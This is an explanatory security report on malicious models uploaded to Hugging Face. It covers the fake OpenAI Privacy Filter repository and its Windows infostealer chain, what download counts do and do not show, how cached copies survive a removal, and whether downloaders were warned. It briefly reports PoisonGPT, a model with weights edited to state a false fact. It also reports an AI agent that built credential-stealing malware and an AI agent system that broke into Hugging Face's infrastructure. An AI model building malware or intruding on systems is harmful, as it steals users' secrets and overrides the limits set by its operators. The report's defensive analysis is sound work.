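New releases attract impersonators because many people search for them before they know what the official page looks like. In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in the official repository openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reported that someone soon posted another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and copied OpenAI's description of the model.

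The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on May 7 and analyzed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer called it a typosquat, but the model's name was an exact copy and the owner's name was not a misspelling of OpenAI. Changing "openai" to "open-oss" takes four single-character edits, so a filter that looked only for near-identical owner names could easily have missed it.

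The fake page linked to OpenAI's real documentation. It differed from the original mainly in its instructions, which were to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. The harmful code was in loader.py, an ordinary Python script.

The script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for damage. This function turned off the check that confirms a web server's identity, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and passed it to PowerShell in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS this step failed, and the script suppressed the error.

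On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the file the script was about to install. The script then downloaded an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. To start the infostealer with the highest privileges, the script created a scheduled task with a name like that of Microsoft Edge's updater, then deleted the task moments later.

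The infostealer took screenshots, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for connecting to other computers, account data from the chat program Discord, and passwords and login cookies saved in web browsers. A stolen cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step, so HiddenLayer advised victims to treat every browser session on the machine as compromised. It also recommended wiping the computer rather than trying to clean it.

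HiddenLayer addressed this advice to people who had run a file from the repository on Windows. People who had only downloaded the files, or had run the script on a Mac, still had malicious copies but had not installed the infostealer.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered both figures almost certainly inflated. The evidence about the likes is strong, because all but ten of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. The uploader had apparently used automatically created accounts to make the repository look popular, and real users then saw it on the trending list.

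The repository was still trending when HiddenLayer published the first version of its warning on the afternoon of May 7. Hugging Face had confirmed that the repository broke the site's rules and removed it by the time HiddenLayer updated the warning early the next morning.

Some of the accounts that had liked the fake OpenAI release also followed a user named anthfu. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under that name, all uploaded on April 24, almost two weeks before it discovered the fake release. Their names, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF, borrowed from well-known models, but the account name did not imitate the publishers'. The repositories contained a slightly different loader.py that fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer included all six in its warning, but it gave no download figures for them and reported only the removal of Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

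Because the script fetched its command from outside the hub, the attacker could change what it installed without editing any repository. On April 26, the server that later supplied the infostealer was distributing a different program. HiddenLayer tentatively linked that program to an earlier attack on users of npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. Someone who ran a file from one of the April repositories could therefore have received different malware from someone who ran the fake Privacy Filter in May.

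## What counts as exposure, and what download counts show about it

A malicious model's download count can be higher than its number of victims, but news reports sometimes treat the two as the same. For example, TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that criminals had spread an infostealer to "more than 240,000 computers", which was the download count of Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Downloading that repository's files infected a computer only if someone then ran one of them on Windows.

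Exposure is any contact an organization has with a malicious file, from requesting it to suffering its effects, so it is broader than infection. The organization may only have to delete one file, or it may have to wipe computers and replace every password stored on them, depending on how far the contact went.

### The stages of exposure

Exposure has five stages. The last one includes derived models, which people make from an existing model by training it further, merging it with another or converting it to a different format.

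| Stage | Evidence that proves it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A log entry for a request for the file | Search for a stored copy |
| Stored | A file whose hash matches the malicious one | Record where it was and when it arrived, then delete it |
| Loaded or run | A record that a program opened the file or started a script from it | Disconnect the computer and investigate; rebuild it if the code may have worked |
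| Had its effect | Stolen data, commands from an attacker, or a false answer that someone used | Rebuild the computer and replace its passwords and keys; for false answers, correct the work that relied on them |
| Passed on | A copy or derived model that someone else received | Tell the recipients, who then have to check their own systems |

The stages don't always occur in this order. A company can pass a file to a customer through its internal mirror without anyone at the company opening it.

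A request is weak evidence that an organization has the file, because programs often contact the hub only to check whether a stored copy is current. Hugging Face also gives organizations a page that shows how much data each member has downloaded and when they last downloaded something, but not which repositories the data came from.

If nobody has opened a stored copy, deleting it is enough. Its location and date are worth recording before deletion, because investigators need them to work out who could have opened it.

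What counts as running depends on the kind of file. Code in a pickle file can run as soon as a program loads the file. The security company Rapid7 describes pickle files on Hugging Face that, when loaded, installed remote access trojans, which are programs that let an attacker control a computer. In the fake OpenAI release, the harmful code was in a separate script that the user had to start.

Proving that malware had no effect is harder than proving that it had one. A connection to recargapopular.com is strong evidence of theft, because the infostealer from the fake release sent stolen data there when HiddenLayer ran it in an isolated environment. A lack of security alerts is much weaker evidence of safety, because the program tried to disable two Windows features that help security software notice attacks.

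For this reason HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the computer without waiting for proof of theft, and not to log in to anything from it until they had. It also advised them to replace every password, login token and access key stored there, and to move any cryptocurrency to a wallet created on a clean device, because wiping a computer removes the malware but does not stop a thief from using passwords already stolen.

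### Applying the stages to difficult cases

Suppose a company finds a file on a developer's disk whose hash matches one that ReversingLabs published for the nullifAI files. The match proves that the file was stored there. If the developer tried to open it with torch.load(), the unusual compression made the attempt fail, and the hidden code did not run. The company can delete the file and take no further action on the computer.

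The developer would have been exposed, however, if they had unpacked the archive and loaded the pickle inside it. That attempt would also have ended in an error, but only after the reverse shell had started. The developer might remember either failure as "the model didn't load", so the company would need to find out which file the program had opened. A recorded connection to the attacker's address would show that the pickle had been loaded. Finding no connection would be reassuring only if the company's network records went back far enough, and the models were on the hub for more than eight months.

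Someone who copied the fake OpenAI release to a Linux computer and ran loader.py went one stage further, to the third stage of exposure, but the attack did not have its intended effect. The script could fetch the attacker's command but then failed to start PowerShell. Changing the command would not have helped the attacker, because the script passed every command to PowerShell. Nothing in HiddenLayer's analysis suggests that the owner needs to wipe the machine. The files are still dangerous, though. If the Linux computer is a file server, a colleague could open the same folder from Windows and run start.bat.

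PoisonGPT contains no hidden program, so loading it doesn't compromise a machine, and nobody has to change their passwords. The harm begins when someone relies on a false answer. A school that had used the model would need to switch to EleutherAI's original and search saved conversations for questions about the moon landing. If it had saved none, a teacher could still confirm that the copy was altered by asking it about the moon landing, but could not find out which students had read the false answer.

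The school would at least know what to look for, because Mithril Security announced which fact it had changed. An attacker who wanted the edit to last would keep it secret, so an organization that learned only that its model's weights had been altered might have to recheck important answers on every subject.

If a developer converts a model with a malicious pickle to safetensors, the derived model contains the weights but not the malicious code, so it is safe to load. However, the computer that did the conversion may have run the code when it opened the pickle. That computer needs to be investigated, unlike computers that received only the converted model.

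If the weights themselves were altered, as in PoisonGPT, converting the model to safetensors would preserve the false answer, provided the conversion kept the numbers unchanged. The developer's computer would be unharmed, but everyone who received the converted model would be exposed. The converted file would have a different hash, so a search for the original hash would miss it. Further training could weaken the false answer or leave it intact, and recipients would have to test the model to find out.

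Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a case in which the stage also depends on the download date. The account Mir2k uploaded two models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Each file contained a Windows trojan after the weights, where programs that load GGUF files do not read, so loading the model did not start the trojan.

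On November 26, 2026, the attacker changed the files' chat templates, the small programs that prepare a conversation for the model. The change added an instruction to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. A user who copied and ran the command would have started the trojan. Files from before that date contain the trojan but not the instruction, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out. A company could have used one of these earlier files every day without running the malware. Before treating the case as storage only, it would have to confirm that nobody had since downloaded the newer version.

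### How Hugging Face counts downloads

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a few chosen files, which it calls query files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model may consist of many files, so counting requests for all of them would record one download many times. By default, the query files are config.json and a few similar files, such as config.yaml. Many libraries have their own rules. For models made with the nemo library, for example, the hub counts requests for every file whose name ends in .nemo.

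The hub's download counts include both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only information about the file, such as its size. Transformers normally sends HEAD requests to check whether locally cached files are up to date, so loading a model that is already on disk can increase the count even though no part of the model is transferred.

The hub also counts repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". The rule for datasets is stricter, and *Datasets Download Stats* says that all files one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download.

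The hub has a special rule for GGUF models. It counts every file as a separate download, because each can work by itself and publishers often offer several versions of a model in one repository. Someone who copies a repository with eight GGUF files adds eight downloads.

Download counts can include automated requests. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model had about 11 downloads when its owner had only viewed its page. Someone replied that Hugging Face's hosted service, which lets visitors try a model in the browser, raised the count when it loaded the model, and offered to see whether Hugging Face could exclude such requests. A program can also raise the count deliberately. Software Mansion's *Function* documents a command that adds to the download counter when an app fetches a file from one of the company's own repositories.

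Other downloads are not counted at all. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, the hub records nothing if users fetch only the weights and the weights are not a query file. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that downloads through a direct link and through Hugging Face's Python library did not raise a model's count. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and the hub counted requests for that file.

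Even the all-time download total can fall. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reports that the total for Qwen3.5-4B, a popular language model, went from 19,704,972 on June 8, 2026, to 18,001,904 on June 13, a drop of 8.6%. Hugging Face called this a known issue and said its team was working on it. To compare two reports about a removed model, a reader therefore needs to know when each author read the counter.

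For an extra fee, Hugging Face gives large customers a more detailed log of every request for their models. The log has separate entries for GET and HEAD requests and a code that distinguishes one user from another. But Hugging Face offers it to the organization that published the model, which for a malicious upload would be the attacker.

### An invented example

Imagine a repository whose only counted file is config.json and whose weights are in a pickle with hidden code. Two companies use it.

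Company A downloaded the model last month and keeps it in the local cache of one computer. The computer runs 20 automated tests each working day, and each test loads the model and sends one HEAD request for config.json. Over 22 working days, these requests add 440 to the model's download count, although Company A receives no new files.

An engineer at Company B downloads only the weights through a direct link and puts them on an internal server. Sixty colleagues copy the weights and load them on their own computers. Company B adds nothing to the download count because nobody there requested config.json from the hub.

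The repository's page shows 440 downloads for the month. All of them came from one computer at Company A, which ran the hidden code 440 times. The count includes none of the 60 infected computers at Company B. Dividing the count by a typical number of requests per user would give a plausible estimate for Company A but miss nearly every victim.

### The 244,000 downloads of the fake OpenAI release

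Open-OSS/privacy-filter had 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or nearly four a second. One computer could produce that count by sending four HEAD requests a second for the same period. If Hugging Face blocked or discarded requests arriving that fast from one address, the attacker could have spread them over several.

HiddenLayer judged that the download count was almost certainly inflated, but its published evidence is about the accounts that liked the repository. It published no similar breakdown of the downloads, and people can download a public model without an account, so the likes are only indirect evidence of inflated downloads. The judgment is still probably right, because whoever bought or created hundreds of accounts to make the repository look popular had the same reason to inflate its downloads.

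Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the requests were genuine. If 99% were artificial, 2,440 genuine requests would remain, but that would not be the number of victims, because some people would have made several requests. Others used Linux or a Mac, where the attack failed, or never ran what they downloaded.

The download count may not have included requests for the dangerous files, loader.py and start.bat. Neither is on Hugging Face's default list of query files, so most or all of the 244,000 requests could have been for a harmless configuration file. Depending on which files the hub counted, a person who followed the fake page's instructions exactly might not have raised the count, while a program that only checked config.json would have raised it each time.

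The download count therefore doesn't support TechRadar's figure of more than 240,000 infected computers. The true number could be in the thousands or very small.

### From downloads to victims

A download count shows that requests for certain files reached the hub. Investigators can use it to decide which removed repository to look into first, especially if the repositories' downloads were counted by the same rule and there is no sign of manipulation. It does not give a minimum number of victims, because all the requests may have come from the uploader, security researchers and automated scanners. For instance, the uploader of the reverse shell disguised as a Qwen2 model may have caused some of its 108 downloads by testing each change.

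The download count does not give a maximum number of affected users either. Düzgün found 2,428 downloads for five malicious GGUF models, the two from Mir2k and three from an account called timdedid. The article's headline claims "2400+ Victims", but its text says the number of affected users must be equal to or lower than the number of downloads. That is a reasonable guess for people who downloaded directly from Hugging Face, but it leaves out those who got a copy elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports a file on Ollama, another site for sharing models, that had the same hash as one of timdedid's files and had been downloaded 173 times there.

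Traces of the malware's effects are better evidence of victims than download counts are. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on 31 malicious repositories that Pluto Security discovered. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by October 28, 2026. It contained a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, but no model. Pluto Security warned that the download count did not equal the number of infected servers.

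Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably all in one organization's cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Nine machines are unlikely to have earned that in six minutes, so there were probably other victims, or the same machines had mined at other times. Neither the wallet nor the download count shows how many organizations were involved.

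In another case, investigators could check where stolen data would have been sent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes malicious models that JFrog discovered in November 2026. The models copied passwords and keys from the victim's computer to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. An AI agent had built the first one and tested it on itself, which exposed the agent's own keys. JFrog found no data from a real victim. This is stronger evidence that no victim ran the code than a low download count would have been, although the code could still have run on a computer whose firewall stopped it from sending anything.

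## What happens to existing copies when a repository is removed

When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, programs that already have a copy usually keep working. Hugging Face's download library, huggingface_hub, uses a stored copy if the repository no longer exists, normally without notifying the user.

### Deletion, disabling, account removal and recall

A model can disappear from the hub because someone deleted its repository, Hugging Face disabled access to it, or the account that owned it is gone. A recall combines removal with an attempt to reach the people who already have copies.

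Hugging Face's content policy says that after reviewing a report, the company may stop ranking the content, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, remove or disable access to it, restrict interactions, ask the owner to change it, or suspend or terminate the account. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes this list in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention telling people who downloaded the content. The policy dates from April 10, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

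| Action | What Hugging Face's rules provide | What someone who requests a file sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a repository | Hugging Face may remove content at its sole discretion | "Repository Not Found" |
| Disabling a repository | The content policy lists this alongside removal | "Access to this resource is disabled" |
| Removing an account | Hugging Face may close an account with or without notice | "Repository Not Found", once its repositories are gone |
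| Recalling a model | Not among the listed actions | A warning, if one reaches them |

Neither error message gives a reason. "Repository Not Found" also appears when a user mistypes a name or lacks permission to see a private repository, and the message advises checking both. The user can't tell whether Hugging Face removed malware or the owner deleted a model after losing interest in it.

Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), Hugging Face tries to delete the contents of a user's repositories within 90 days when the user cancels their account. It does not delete copies "made by us or other Users". Anyone who publishes a repository also grants other users a permanent license to use and reproduce its contents. Those users download at their own risk, so they are responsible for checking their copies.

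### What the library does when the repository is gone

Suppose a company's server loads a model every time it restarts and has the weights in its local cache. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* contains the steps the library follows when the program asks for the weights file:

1. If the program asked for a full commit hash and the cache has the file from that commit, the library returns the file at once, without contacting the hub.
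2. Otherwise, the library sends the hub a HEAD request for the file's size, its commit hash and a code that identifies its contents.
3. If the hub replies normally, the library downloads the file only if the cache lacks that version.
4. If the hub replies that the repository doesn't exist, or that access to it is disabled, the library looks up the last commit it recorded for the requested version. It then returns the cached file from that commit and logs nothing about the missing repository.
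5. If the cache has no such file, the library stops with an error.

According to comments in the code, the developers added the fourth step so that programs would keep running when the internet connection fails, the hub is down or a user's access token is invalid. The hub gives the same reply for a missing repository as for a private one that the user isn't logged in to see, so the library can't tell a deletion from a login problem.

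That difficulty doesn't arise with disabled repositories, because the hub identifies them explicitly. The library has a separate error type for them, but it is classed as a kind of general web error, and the library responds to nearly all such errors by looking for a cached copy. Hugging Face could make the library stop for disabled repositories instead of looking for a cached copy, without affecting anyone whose token had expired.

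This account is based on the library's code. Hugging Face's *test_utils_errors.py*, part of the library's test suite, checks that the library recognizes missing and disabled repositories, but it does not test what happens to a cached file afterward. Releases 1.x use the same fallback as older releases. A program built on the library may add its own checks and stop earlier.

However, a developer who had read only Hugging Face's official guide, *Downloading files*, would expect a program to stop once Hugging Face had deleted the model. The guide includes a missing repository among the errors that the download function raises, and states that the function returns the last cached version "if networking is off".

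Users can also have the library put files in a folder of their choice instead of the cache. If the repository is then disabled, the library logs a warning that it couldn't access the hub to check for an update and is using the existing file. An administrator who read only the beginning of the warning would probably suspect a network problem, though the hub's error message later in the line could show that the repository was disabled. If the program asks for a full commit hash and the folder's records match it, the library makes no request and logs no warning.

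If the repository still exists but the requested file or commit does not, the library stops with an error, unless the program asked for a full commit hash and already has the file. Deleting only the infected weights would therefore stop a program that requests their latest version, while deleting the whole repository would not.

A company may first notice a removal when it sets up a new server with an empty cache. If the repository no longer exists, the library reports that. If Hugging Face disabled the repository, the final error message advises the user to check the internet connection, and the hub's actual reply appears only earlier in the error output. An engineer could easily work around the error by copying the file from a server that still has it.

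A developer can prevent the fallback by setting `force_download=True`, which makes the library download a fresh copy or fail if it can't. Few companies would want this for everyday use, because every restart would download the whole model again.

### Fixing the commit hash

A program that requests a full commit hash gets the same files every time, whatever the repository's owner does later. A company that had pinned an earlier commit of a Mir2k model would not have received the instruction the attacker added later, but its file would still have contained the trojan. Pinning a hash also protects against an attacker who takes over the name of a publisher that has left the hub, because the attacker's files would have a different commit hash.

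The disadvantage is that the program stops contacting the hub once it has the files. If the commit was malicious from the start, the program will keep loading it without any sign that Hugging Face removed the repository.

A program without a fixed hash also keeps using the cached file after a removal, but it contacts the hub each time, which gives Hugging Face a chance to warn the user. In 1.x releases of the library, the hub can attach a warning to any reply, including an error, and the library writes the warning to the program's log. The code doesn't show whether Hugging Face has used this feature for a malicious model. A program with a fixed hash and a stored file would miss the warning because it sends no request.

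Companies can keep using fixed hashes and still find out about removals by running a separate script that queries the hub about each of their models once a day. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* lists a "disabled" property among the information available about a repository. For a deleted repository, the script would get the "not found" error. Someone would then have to investigate, since the publisher might only have made the model private.

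Updates can leave malicious files behind as well. When the library downloads a newer version of a file into the cache, it keeps the previous one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. If a publisher replaces an infected file with a clean one, a computer may end up with both, and a program that requests the old commit will still load the infected file. When the user has chosen a download folder instead, the library deletes the outdated file before it downloads the replacement. This removes the malware, but also the copy an investigator would need to examine.

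### Mirrors, container images and backups

An internal mirror can continue to distribute a model after the hub has stopped. Developers can set the library to send its requests to a mirror instead of Hugging Face without changing the rest of their code. If the mirror supplies its stored files without checking the hub, a computer that has never had the model can download it months after the removal. The library receives an ordinary reply, so it does not report an error.

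A mirror that checks the hub and passes on its errors would stop new downloads, but computers that already had the file would still use their cached copies. The company therefore has to delete the file from both the mirror and the caches, and it needs to know how its mirror responds when the original is removed.

Hugging Face also speeds up downloads by delivering large files through CloudFront, a worldwide network of servers that keeps copies of files for 24 hours by default. Hugging Face's download guide says this causes no problems because the network stores each file under its hash, so users can't receive an outdated version. That explanation covers updates, but the guide does not discuss removals. Links to these servers are signed, and the hub should stop issuing new links after a removal, but someone who already had a link might still be able to use it for a short time.

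A container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, may also contain a copy of the model. Each time a server starts the program, it creates a new container from the image, so deleting the model from a running container doesn't remove it from the next one. The company has to build a new image without the model and delete the old image from every server that stores it.

A backup can likewise restore a model that a company has already deleted. Hugging Face's 1.x releases tag the cache folder as one that backup programs may skip. If they skip it, restoring a backup won't bring back malware from the cache. But the company also loses a way to find out which models a computer held on a particular date, which it might need if someone has since emptied the cache. The tag doesn't cover models in other folders, so backups are more likely to contain them.

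### Uploads under new names

People sometimes put removed models back online. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before removing the models, which also gave these users time to save them.

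Those users preserved models they wanted, but few people would make the same effort for malware. A malicious model is more likely to return because its uploader tries again, a researcher republishes it, or someone copies it without knowing it is malicious. JFrog found the code from goober2 in other repositories soon after the original disappeared. Mithril Security kept a copy of PoisonGPT available under the company's own name.

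Hugging Face stores files under their hashes, so when it removes a malicious file, it could search every other repository for the same hash. This would find exact copies, even if renamed, but not slightly altered versions, such as the nearly identical reverse-shell files that Casey and colleagues found.

### The evidence that disappears

While a repository is public, anyone can record its commit history, its model card, and the names, sizes and hashes of its files. Once it is removed, people outside Hugging Face have to rely on what someone saved. For example, a company can still search its computers for the nullifAI files by their published hashes, but not for the reported 23andMe model, because the page that would have supplied its hash no longer exists.

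Investigators also need the commit history. If nobody had recorded when the attacker changed the Mir2k models, for example, a company would have to examine its own file to find out which version it had.

Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, but that discussion may be hard to find after the repository is removed, because people would normally look for it from the repository's page. Hugging Face also publishes a collection of the takedown notices it has received. The collection can remain available after the repositories are removed, but it would not necessarily include a model that the company removed after its own scan or a researcher's private message.

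Hugging Face may also have information about a removed repository, since its terms allow it to keep users' information for legal reasons and in its normal backups. An outside investigator would have to ask the company for that information, and the company may not have kept the files.

Hugging Face still needs to block malware downloads quickly. The fake OpenAI release was at the top of the trending list, where more people would see it every hour. Disabling a repository can protect them as quickly as deleting it, and lets Hugging Face decide later which files to keep.

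An attacker who can still edit a repository after visitors are blocked could delete the evidence. In the public discussion *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owners of a hosted application that Hugging Face had flagged it but that they should still be able to open and edit it, and offered to restore it once they had fixed the problem. That is reasonable for an image gallery with some unsuitable pictures, but for malware, Hugging Face would need to lock out the owner or save its own copy first.

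Researchers can preserve much of the evidence before they report a model. They can save:

- the full repository name and the time they viewed it
- every commit hash, with its date
- the name, size and SHA-256 hash of each file in each commit
- the model card and the download count
- the files themselves, on an isolated computer and without loading them

Hugging Face could also replace a malicious repository's page with a notice giving the reason for the removal, the dates and the file hashes. Publishing the hashes would carry little risk because they contain no working code. Someone might use them to look for surviving copies of the malware, but companies have far more to gain from using them to find copies on their own systems. Hugging Face might need to make exceptions for removals that protect someone's privacy, where even a model's name could cause harm.

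When neither Hugging Face nor a researcher has published these details, the best remaining source may be a company that downloaded the model. Its local cache records the commit hash and stores large files under their SHA-256 hashes. If the company saves these hashes before deleting the files, it can share them so other organizations can search for the same model.

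## Whether warnings reached those who had downloaded the files

In the four best-documented cases of malicious models on Hugging Face, the warning came from whoever found or made the model. There is no known public record of Hugging Face contacting the people who had downloaded the models.

### When the warnings came

| Case | Discovered | Removed | Public warning | Indicators in the warning | Direct notice to downloaders |
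|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Mithril Security made it | After the warning | July 2023, by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security | Repository names and the altered fact | None known |
| goober2 and related models | By February 2024 | goober2 before the warning, star23/baller13 after it | February 2024, by JFrog | Repository names, IP addresses and ports | None known |
| nullifAI | By January 20, 2025 | Within 24 hours of the report on January 20 | February 6, 2025, by ReversingLabs | Two repository names, one IP address, four SHA-1 file hashes | None known |
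| Fake OpenAI release | May 7, 2026 | By early on May 8 | May 7, 2026, by HiddenLayer | Seven repository names, six SHA-256 file hashes, network addresses, traces on infected computers | None known |

People who had downloaded a nullifAI model got no public warning until ReversingLabs (2025) announced its findings on February 6, more than two weeks after the models were removed from the hub. The company doesn't explain the delay. It may have wanted to give Hugging Face time to fix Picklescan, since its post described a way to get past that scanner, but it could have published the repository names and file hashes in January and described the method later.

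HiddenLayer warned the public about the fake OpenAI release the day it discovered it, while the repository was still available and before it had finished analyzing the malware. Its May 7 post told victims to disconnect the computer from sensitive networks, replace the passwords and keys stored on it, and run a full antivirus scan. By the next morning, HiddenLayer was recommending that they wipe the computer first. A victim who followed the earlier advice might have typed new passwords into an infected machine.

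The first version of HiddenLayer's post also covered only one repository, and the revised version added the six from the account anthfu. HiddenLayer had promised to update the post, but readers had to return to it to see the changes. Someone with a list of downloaders can send them a second message instead.

News coverage spread the warning further. The following week, The Hacker News (2026) listed all seven repositories and several of the attacker's web addresses but not the file hashes, so a company that wanted to search for renamed copies would have needed HiddenLayer's own post.

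At least one warning appeared on a forum read by likely victims. TokenFeed's *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead*, a short, joking news item, credits the Reddit user charles25565 with identifying the malware and reporting it to Hugging Face and Microsoft. The user posted in r/LocalLLaMA, a group for people who run language models on their own computers. TokenFeed gives no date, so it's unclear whether this warning came before HiddenLayer's.

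### What Hugging Face told the public

PoisonGPT's page, *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, still shows the repository's name and a notice that Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's terms and content guidelines. The notice does not mention the model's false answer about the moon landing or include advice for people who have a copy.

The surviving copy, hosted under Mithril's own name as *mithril-security/gpt-j-6B*, could have misled them further. More than two years after the upload, Hugging Face labeled a file of altered weights on that page "Safe". The label is correct in that the scan found no dangerous code, but a user who had heard about the removal and found this page might have concluded that their own copy was harmless.

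Hugging Face has since added more scan results to its pages, from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) said the results would help users judge files "before they download them". If VirusTotal's verdict on a file changes in June, a person who downloaded the file in May will see the new verdict only by revisiting the page.

Hugging Face's known responses to these cases also focused on future downloads. The company improved Picklescan after the nullifAI report, and The Next Web describes partnerships with JFrog and the cloud security company Wiz to improve scanning. In the PoisonGPT case, a Hugging Face spokesperson told Vice that the company's existing procedures were designed "to limit the reach of such an event". The statement mentioned moderation but not the people who had made the 40 or so downloads.

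Hugging Face could still have emailed some downloaders privately, and they would have had little reason to publish the message. No organization is known to have said publicly that it learned from Hugging Face or a published warning that it had one of these models. But organizations often keep such discoveries to themselves, so their silence doesn't show that the warnings reached no one.

JFrog thought the users who reported star23/baller8 as dangerous were victims. If JFrog was right, victims warned Hugging Face, which blocked the model. Nothing indicates that anyone then warned the other people who had downloaded it.

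### When Hugging Face contacted its users

Hugging Face has emailed users about other security problems. In 2024 it discovered that an intruder might have obtained secrets from Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations of AI models. The secrets included access tokens, which let a program use someone's Hugging Face account. According to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, the company revoked the exposed tokens and emailed the affected users before it announced the leak.

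In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company was still checking whether the intruder had also obtained customer or partner data, and it promised to contact any affected parties directly "as required". In the meantime it advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether there was a notification feed for future security incidents.

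Both incidents involved Hugging Face's own systems, where the company could identify those affected from the accounts and credentials involved. The phrase "as required" also suggests that the company was considering legal or contractual obligations. When an outsider uploads malware, however, Hugging Face only distributes the file, and many people who download it may have no account.

However, people who download malware may need a warning more than the Spaces users did. Hugging Face could revoke the Spaces tokens itself, so those users had some protection even if they never opened the email. It can't delete a file from someone's computer or change their other passwords.

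Hugging Face also has its own reason to warn downloaders. The code in alshaya/mobilenet copied environment variables, which can include Hugging Face tokens. Someone who stole a token might be able to change the victim's models and infect everyone who uses them. Hugging Face could prevent that by revoking the tokens of accounts that downloaded the malicious file, and it would then have to tell the account owners why.

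### Whom the hub could reach

Most public models can be downloaded without an account, so Hugging Face cannot have an email address for every downloader. It does receive information with each request. The detailed logs that it sells to publishers, described in Hugging Face's guide to Publisher Analytics, show for each request:

- the time, the repository's name and the type of request
- a code for the hub's reply
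- a hash of the user's account ID if they were logged in, or of their IP address if they were not
- the country and the region or city
- the program that made the request

The hashes are "non-reversible", so a publisher can't turn one back into an account name or an IP address. Hugging Face may still be able to identify the accounts by hashing every account ID and checking for matches. This would fail only if the company mixes in a random value that it does not keep.

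HTTP status codes would help the hub choose whom to contact. Code 200 on a request for a file means that the hub sent it. Code 304 is good evidence that the user already had a current copy. Code 302 redirects the user to another server and doesn't show that the download finished.

The exported logs would not be enough for a precise notice, though, because they omit file names. In the fake OpenAI release, someone who fetched only the configuration file would look the same as someone who fetched loader.py. Each request's address does include the file name, so Hugging Face may have it in its internal records.

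Anonymous users are harder to contact from their IP addresses. If the address belongs to a company's network, Hugging Face could write to the network's administrator. If the user was at home, usually only the internet provider knows which customer had the address at the time of the download, and Hugging Face would have to persuade the provider to forward a warning.

Even a logged-in user may not be the right person to contact. A company's internal mirror might use an account created years ago by an engineer who has since left. Hugging Face would see one download even if hundreds of employees had received the file from the mirror. The warning would need to ask the recipient to forward it to the company's security team.

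Gated repositories offer the best information about who may have downloaded the files. Users must log in and request access before downloading, so Hugging Face has a list of those who were granted it. Attackers who want many victims have little reason to gate their own repositories, but the list would be valuable if someone took over a genuine publisher's gated repository and replaced its files.

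Hugging Face's guide does not make clear how long the company keeps request records. The guide's sample data includes daily download totals from January 2021, so the company seems to keep totals for years, but totals do not identify anyone. The company also has to set up a special data export for each publisher that buys the detailed logs, so it may not keep the same information, or keep it as long, for every repository.

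The number of people a notice could reach would depend on how long Hugging Face kept its records. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have identified only the people who downloaded the nullifAI models during the models' last month on the hub. The same 30 days would probably have covered everyone who downloaded the fake OpenAI release, which was discovered within about a day of becoming popular.

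### How software registries warn users

People can also download packages from npm and PyPI without an account. Warnings can still reach developers because the system doesn't depend on a record of who downloaded what. Someone publishes an advisory in a standard format, and a tool on the developer's side compares it with the list of packages their project needs.

GitHub, the code-sharing company that owns npm, publishes such advisories in a public database. Most security teams learn about software flaws from CVEs, the numbered entries in an international catalog of vulnerabilities. When GitHub began publishing malware advisories, it explained that malware doesn't qualify for a CVE and that the registry has usually removed it already. CVEs leave out malicious models too, so a security team that relies on them may learn about the weakness in Picklescan but not that one of its own developers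 has a nullifAI file.

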